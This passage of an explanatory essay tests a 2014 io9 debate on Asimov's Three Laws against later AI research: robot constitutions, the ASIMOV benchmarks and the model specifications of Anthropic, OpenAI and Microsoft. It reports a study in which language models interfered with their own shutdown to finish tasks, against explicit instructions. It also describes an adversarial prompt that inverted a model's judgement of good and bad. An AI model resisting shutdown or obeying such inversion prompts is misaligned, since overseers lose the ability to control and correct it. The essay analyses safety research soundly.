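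Rad Geek does not mention that the io9 article had raised the issue. Dvorsky asked both men whether the Laws were substrate chauvinist, in that they keep robots subservient whatever their abilities. Goertzel said "Absolutely" and explained that Asimov's societies gave humans more rights than humanoid robots, and that the Laws were meant to maintain that order. But he did not call this a reason to reject the Laws. The article treats it as one of several shortcomings, whereas Rad Geek considers it sufficient reason to reject them.

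The objection depends on the robots being able to feel. A dishwasher that can't refuse an order isn't a slave, and neither is a much more intelligent machine that has no experiences. If the machines do have experiences, the objection applies to more than Asimov's robots. Helm's preferred AI would work out what people would want on reflection and then pursue it, so it too would exist to serve purposes its makers chose. One could reply that a machine that truly wants to help isn't a slave, since no part of it wants anything else. Rad Geek would be unlikely to accept this, because the complaint is that the makers have the power to design those wants. The remaining dispute is whether a desire that somebody else designed can be your own, which a better-worded law would not resolve.

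### Conscious machines by accident

Helm avoids the problem by hoping that conscious machines never exist. He told Dvorsky that it would be unwise to make an AI conscious, and that people "won't just bungle into consciousness by accident", because it would take a great deal of effort and knowledge. He said that most developers are ethical and will avoid it, especially as they could build advanced thinking machines just as easily without the moral burden. He allowed one exception, a "showboating fool" who does it to be first.

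Helm offers very little argument for this prediction. He also says that people are made of atoms, so a conscious machine is possible in principle. But evolution produced conscious animals without aiming at consciousness. It took a very long time, and engineers may work quite differently, but it is at least one case of consciousness arising by accident. Helm's view is right only if developers can pursue intelligence without also producing consciousness. That may be possible, but he gives io9 no reason to think so.

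His claim also fits badly with his answer to Dvorsky's last question, where he said that people still understand too little to start programming a solution. Even the most ethical developers could not be confident that they had avoided making a conscious machine if they understood so little.

The question remains open in 2026. When the AI company Anthropic announced a research programme on the welfare of its models in April 2025, it acknowledged that there was no scientific consensus on whether present or future AI systems could be conscious. Without an accepted test for consciousness, a developer who followed Helm's advice could not check whether it had worked, and so could not rule out having built what Rad Geek describes.

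## Have AI systems built since 2014 borne it out?

Roboticists told Singer in 2009 that they could not build in the Laws because the Laws are in English, and "how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) repeat the remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* because that obstacle has gone. Anyone can now type the Three Laws into a language model, which will apply them, though imperfectly.

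A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, which also teaches it a good deal about how people use words such as "harm". They then train it to give answers that people prefer. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model is trained to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the first model until the second gives its answers high scores. "Constitutional AI" replaces many of those human comparisons with a constitution, a written statement of principles. A model criticises and rewrites answers using these principles, and the results become training data. Developers can also put rules in the prompt, the text that the model receives before each question, which is quicker because it needs no further training.

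Neither method writes a fixed law into the software. Training makes answers that fit a principle more likely, and a rule in the prompt is one influence on the answer among many. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, warns that the models in use do not yet fully match it. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document for its model Claude, has a similar warning. Dvorsky feared that a machine would revise its core programming, but these systems have no line of code that holds the rule. The usual worry is that the model may not follow the rule.

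### Robot constitutions

Google DeepMind has tried written rules on real robots. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi et al., 2024) describes a fleet that carried out 77,000 trials in four office buildings over seven months. A language model received a description of what a robot's camera saw and proposed tasks, and a second prompt filtered out the unsuitable ones. Both prompts included a "robot constitution" that began with an altered version of Asimov's Laws. The researchers dropped the First Law's clause about inaction, as the engineers do in "Little Lost Robot". They also put self-protection above obedience, because people's requests endangered these robots more than the robots endangered people. A robot with these rules would refuse an order that put it in danger, such as the order to fetch selenium on Mercury in "Runaround".

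To test the rules, the researchers set up five scenes containing things the robot should leave alone, such as sharp objects, lifelike toy animals and people. Only 9 of 50 tasks proposed without the rules were safe and feasible, compared with 35 of 50 proposed with them. When the filter used the rules too, 25 of the 30 tasks that passed it were acceptable. Asimov's laws may explain little of this improvement, because the constitution also had narrower rules against touching sharp objects or lifting anything heavier than a book. In the one scene for which the paper prints the filter's replies, every rejection under the constitution refers to one of those narrower rules. Ahn and colleagues also did not rely on the prompt alone for safety. Their robots stopped if the force on a joint grew too high, and each had a physical stop button.

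A hand-written list covers only what its writers thought of, so Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, generated rules from examples. They took ordinary pictures of homes and offices and asked a model how to make each scene riskier, for instance by adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The model then invented a role for the robot and wrote instructions ranging from sensible to dangerous, along with rules to exclude the dangerous ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

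This produced far too many rules, so a merging program added a rule to the constitution only if it did not repeat an existing one or raise an ethical conflict. In a separate process, a model amended the rules by repeatedly generating a case in which following a rule would turn out badly and rewriting the rule to deal with it. For the First Law, it generated the case of a robot surgeon that refuses to operate because surgery injures the patient. It then added a provision about minimising harm, which is similar to a fallback in Tait's revision.

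The researchers tested these constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, which combines the altered pictures with situations based on American hospital injury reports and dilemmas from sources including science fiction. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had to decide whether an instruction violated the constitution, and the score is how often its verdict matched people's view of whether the instruction was undesirable. They also ran an "adversary mode", in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to adhere strictly to any constitution it had. The paper reports dozens of results, including these:

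| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversary mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| "Good Person", two lines, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In normal mode, the model scored 1.5 points better with the Laws than with no constitution, a difference too small to mean much. The comparison is also uneven, because without a constitution the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than whether it violated a constitution.

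A constitution added at most about five points when the model's judgement was sound. When an adversary prompt inverted that judgement, the Laws nearly doubled the score, and the long generated list did better still. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules leave less to interpretation. A model can apply a rule against leaving a fenced area without any view about goodness, whereas "Good Person" depends on the judgement that the prompt inverted. The test is artificial because the same prompt also ordered the model to respect the constitution, and a machine with bad aims of its own would have no such order.

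Helm told io9 that no patch for the Laws exists, and here automatic patching made them worse in both modes. But patching helped in another test, which used seven driving situations where an attacker had already made the main model produce a dangerous command. A second model checked each command against the Laws, this time including the Zeroth. It judged five of the seven correctly with the original wording and all seven after five amendments. Seven cases are very few, but the results don't support Helm's claim as a general rule, and they suggest that each patch needs testing.

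The model judged written instructions without moving a robot, and the researchers say their constitutions are for research, not for deployments that need safety guarantees. One of their main arguments for written rules is that people can read and change them, but the best overall constitution runs to about 300,000 characters, which few people will read.

### The mind that interprets the rules

Results from the hospital part of the benchmark are a small illustration of Goertzel's point that the Laws depend on the mind interpreting them. Adding the Three Laws lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 92.0%. The hospital part has only 163 human-labelled answers, so each change comes to a handful of answers at most.

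Both models interpret the text far better than the Golem Genie would, because they have plenty of common sense about ordinary cases, but they still make mistakes. In a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues asked a model to check whether cutting a banana was constitutional, and it objected because the banana was fragile. It also objected to cutting an egg on the grounds that an egg is a living thing, though some people would agree.

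Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) go much further in *SciFi-Benchmark*. They infer from their results that modern AI does not go wrong by misreading instructions, a favourite plot device. They also think the results challenge Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. They had a model recall 824 works about robots and AI, mostly fiction, and turn the crucial decisions into multiple-choice questions. The evaluation used 51 questions from six works, including "Runaround", and counted only the 189 answers on which all the human raters agreed. The machines' decisions in the original works matched the raters' views 21.2% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched them 79.4% of the time with no constitution, 91.0% with the Three Laws and 95.8% with the Laws amended once.

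The first inference is reasonable for misreadings like the one in which an AI told to make paperclips fills the universe with them, although there were only three raters and the model had already been trained on the stories. The second does not follow, and their own adversary test is evidence against it. The same model's score fell from 79.4% to 23.3% when it was told to swap good and bad. A short prompt reversed how the model used its intelligence and its grasp of what people value, without reducing either.

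AI systems can also recognize a harm and fail to avoid it without any such prompt. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of research on robot models, covers a test called AgentSafe, which is based on the Three Laws. Many of the systems noticed a hazard and then failed to plan around it. In another test in the survey, the most cautious of eight systems refused only 10% of openly hazardous tasks. Newer models do better. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave four unsafe instructions to six recent models controlling robots, and four of the models refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials, which still falls short of the First Law's absolute ban on harming humans.

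### Precepts or character

Anthropic has come close to adopting Goertzel's view that precepts can serve as a rough guide for a machine that already has an ethical sense. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company mostly chooses to guide its model through good values and judgement rather than clear rules. It compares Claude to senior professionals, whom people trust to use their judgement without a rigid checklist. An earlier constitution was basically a list of principles, as The Decoder points out, but the company decided that a model would cope better with unfamiliar situations if it was also given the reasons for the principles.

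Anthropic still uses some fixed prohibitions, which it calls "hard constraints", for a few high-stakes cases, because fixed rules are more predictable and easier to test. One example, cited by Fortune (2026), is never providing meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. Even for these constraints, the company explains its reasons and hopes that Claude will agree with them. A columnist in ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* objects that this looks like an invitation to debate the limits, and doubts that the constitution does much to keep Claude safe or even predictable.

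Anthropic's approach only partly matches Goertzel's view, because he thought the instincts came before the rules. Anthropic uses the constitution to produce training data, so its precepts help form the instincts they are later supposed to guide. Goertzel did not consider this possibility, which makes it hard to distinguish a rule from an ethical sense as he did.

OpenAI relies more on a chain of command, in which its models should follow the company first, then developers, then users. This addresses Singer's worry about a robot that obeys just anyone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, calls the arrangement a "deontological chain of command", so one of the world's most widely used AI products now uses the deontological ethics that Helm said no one took seriously. OpenAI has also rejected anything like the Zeroth Law. It explains that benefiting humanity is the company's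 goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own.

Microsoft goes further towards obedience. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that the company aims to build subordinate, controllable systems. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that ranks human control above an AI's capability, autonomy and task completion. The draft requires models to accept being shut down, according to THE Journal. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how a model trained on it would behave.

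All three documents set out what a company wants, and none is evidence that its approach works better than the others. The adversary results above are a reason to doubt that Goertzel was right to dismiss a core of precepts, because explicit rules helped most when the model's own sense of right and wrong had failed.

### Instructions that models broke

In his chapter, Helm predicted that a capable machine would get around any rule that stood between it and its goal. The second version of the ASIMOV benchmark shows that breaking a rule is not always evidence of this behavior.

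Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, gave models a picture and a physical limit, such as a robot being unable to lift more than 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to the objects that met the limit. An answer counted as a violation if any point landed on an object that didn't meet it. Over 164 pictures, the models violated the limit between 38.6% and 75% of the time. Yet the leading models at the time could name the most likely injury in a written scenario more than 90% of the time.

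These models broke rules because they often misjudged, from a generated picture, how heavy an object was or whether a gripper would hold it. Further training on just 200 examples helped a good deal, giving a Gemini robotics model a lower violation rate than any of the major models tested. Even a machine designed to obey a rule can break it this way, a problem neither Helm nor Goertzel mentioned to io9.

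An experiment on shutdown comes closer to what Helm had in mind. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they could finish. Several leading models sometimes interfered with the shutdown to complete the task, even when their instructions explicitly said not to. In some versions of the test they did so up to 97% of the time. That figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, because the rate depended heavily on the wording and placement of the instruction, and the models had two conflicting orders, much like Speedy. But as in the chapter, a rule blocked a task and the model removed the obstacle. The researchers could observe this happening, in models far weaker than the chapter's machine.

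The newest version of Google DeepMind's benchmark also focuses more on action. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the model planning a robot's work refuses unsafe calls to its tools, can tell whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. The planning model released with it has improved at following safety instructions and can stop a robot when someone comes too close. However, its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), prohibits safety-critical uses, including in healthcare and transport. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists what existing benchmarks leave out, including whether a real robot reacts in time from start to finish.

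### Build first or understand first

AI companies took Goertzel's approach of building increasingly capable systems, putting them into use and studying what went wrong. He had told io9, in the interview reprinted by Gizmodo Australia, that this "is how most radical advances have happened".

Developers who train models on constitutions have mostly skipped the mathematics that Helm wanted between philosophy and engineering. Anthropic trains Claude on a long document of moral prose without first defining "harm" in symbols. A benchmark score provides some of the precision he wanted, but it measures only how one model behaved on one set of questions.

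The evidence does not fully support Goertzel either, since experiments on early systems have so far produced many more measurements than theories. One automatic amendment to the Three Laws raised their normal-mode score on the science-fiction questions by almost five points but lowered it on the ASIMOV benchmark by two. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that amendments need to be checked by measurement, whereas a good theory would have let them predict which ones would work.

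MIRI lost confidence in its research programme. In December 2020 it told supporters that the research directions it had opened in 2017 alongside its older mathematical work had largely failed. In a January 2024 strategy update it reversed its 2014 plan and put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

MIRI still disagreed with Goertzel. It had given up on finishing the theory in time, but it believed that building first could end in disaster. Goertzel's method has worked in the experiments since 2014, but every system in them was weak enough for people to switch off, correct and try again. Both men would have expected the method to work under those conditions, so the experiments cannot settle the disagreement.
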